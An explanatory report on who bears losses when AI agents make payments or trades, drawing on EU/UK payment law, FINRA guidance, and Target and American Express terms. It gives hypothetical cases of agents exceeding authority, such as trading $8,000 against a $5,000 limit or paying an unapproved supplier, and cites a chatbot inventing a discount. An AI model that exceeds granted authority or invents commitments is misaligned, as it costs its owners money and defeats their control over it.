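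Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, although a customer who was grossly negligent can bear the whole loss. The agent's owner could argue that agreeing to let it pay one supplier is not consent to pay another. The bank could answer that the agent used the agreed procedure, or that giving it the credentials was grossly negligent. Both laws predate language-model agents that could be given payment credentials, and the consent test doesn't settle which side is right.

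Companies may also be responsible for what their agents promise other people. Trout and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. That case concerned a company's statements to a customer, so it doesn't settle whether a bank must refund a payment that a customer's own agent made.

### What brokers owe when an agent exceeds its authority

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokers on behalf of the industry. Its *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), which gives guidance for 2026, lists the risk that agents "may act beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority".

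If a client lets an agent trade up to $5,000 a day and it trades $8,000, it has exceeded its actual authority. If it instead spends $4,000 on shares the client would never have wanted, it has stayed within its actual authority but done something the client didn't intend. A hard limit can block trades beyond the first $5,000, but avoiding the unwanted purchase depends largely on the model's judgement.

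FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, when to require human oversight, how to record the agent's actions and how to restrict them. Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, states in a later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, that the post creates no new legal requirements. The post lists agents that execute trades among the types brokers are beginning to explore.

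Existing duties still apply. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision, whatever technology it uses. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. A broker therefore can't avoid responsibility for supervision by blaming its agent. But FINRA's guidance does not specify who must compensate a customer for a bad trade, and it covers agents that firms use, not those that customers connect to their own accounts.

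### What sellers and card issuers promise

Where the law leaves open who bears a loss, a contract can sometimes assign it to either the customer or the company. TechSpot reports that the American retailer Target updated its terms before introducing an AI shopping assistant, and that customers might have to pay for items the assistant orders by mistake. Bankr promised to repay its users after the theft from 14 wallets in May 2026, but owners can't count on a company to do that.

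American Express has gone further than the law seems to require. In April 2026 it announced protection against mistaken purchases by registered agents, as Fortune (2026) reported. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* promised this protection "in the future" and set several conditions:

- The customer must use a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered with the company and use its software for developers.
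- The agent must send American Express a purchase intent, a record of what the customer wanted, which the customer has confirmed.
- The customer must first try to return the item, where that is possible.

If the purchase deviates from the confirmed intent, American Express's protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. American Express may reject claims where the intent is subjective or impossible to verify, and gives the words "best" and "really nice" as examples. It also reserves the right to change the terms.

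Suppose a customer asks for blue running shoes in size 10 for under $120, and the agent buys a red pair for $150. The customer has a good claim, because anyone can compare the order with the request. If the customer asks for the best running shoes and the agent chooses a bad pair, the claim will probably fail.

Code that compared the colour, size and price with the request before the payment could therefore have caught many of the errors that American Express promises to cover. The customer still bears the cost of the agent's poor judgement.
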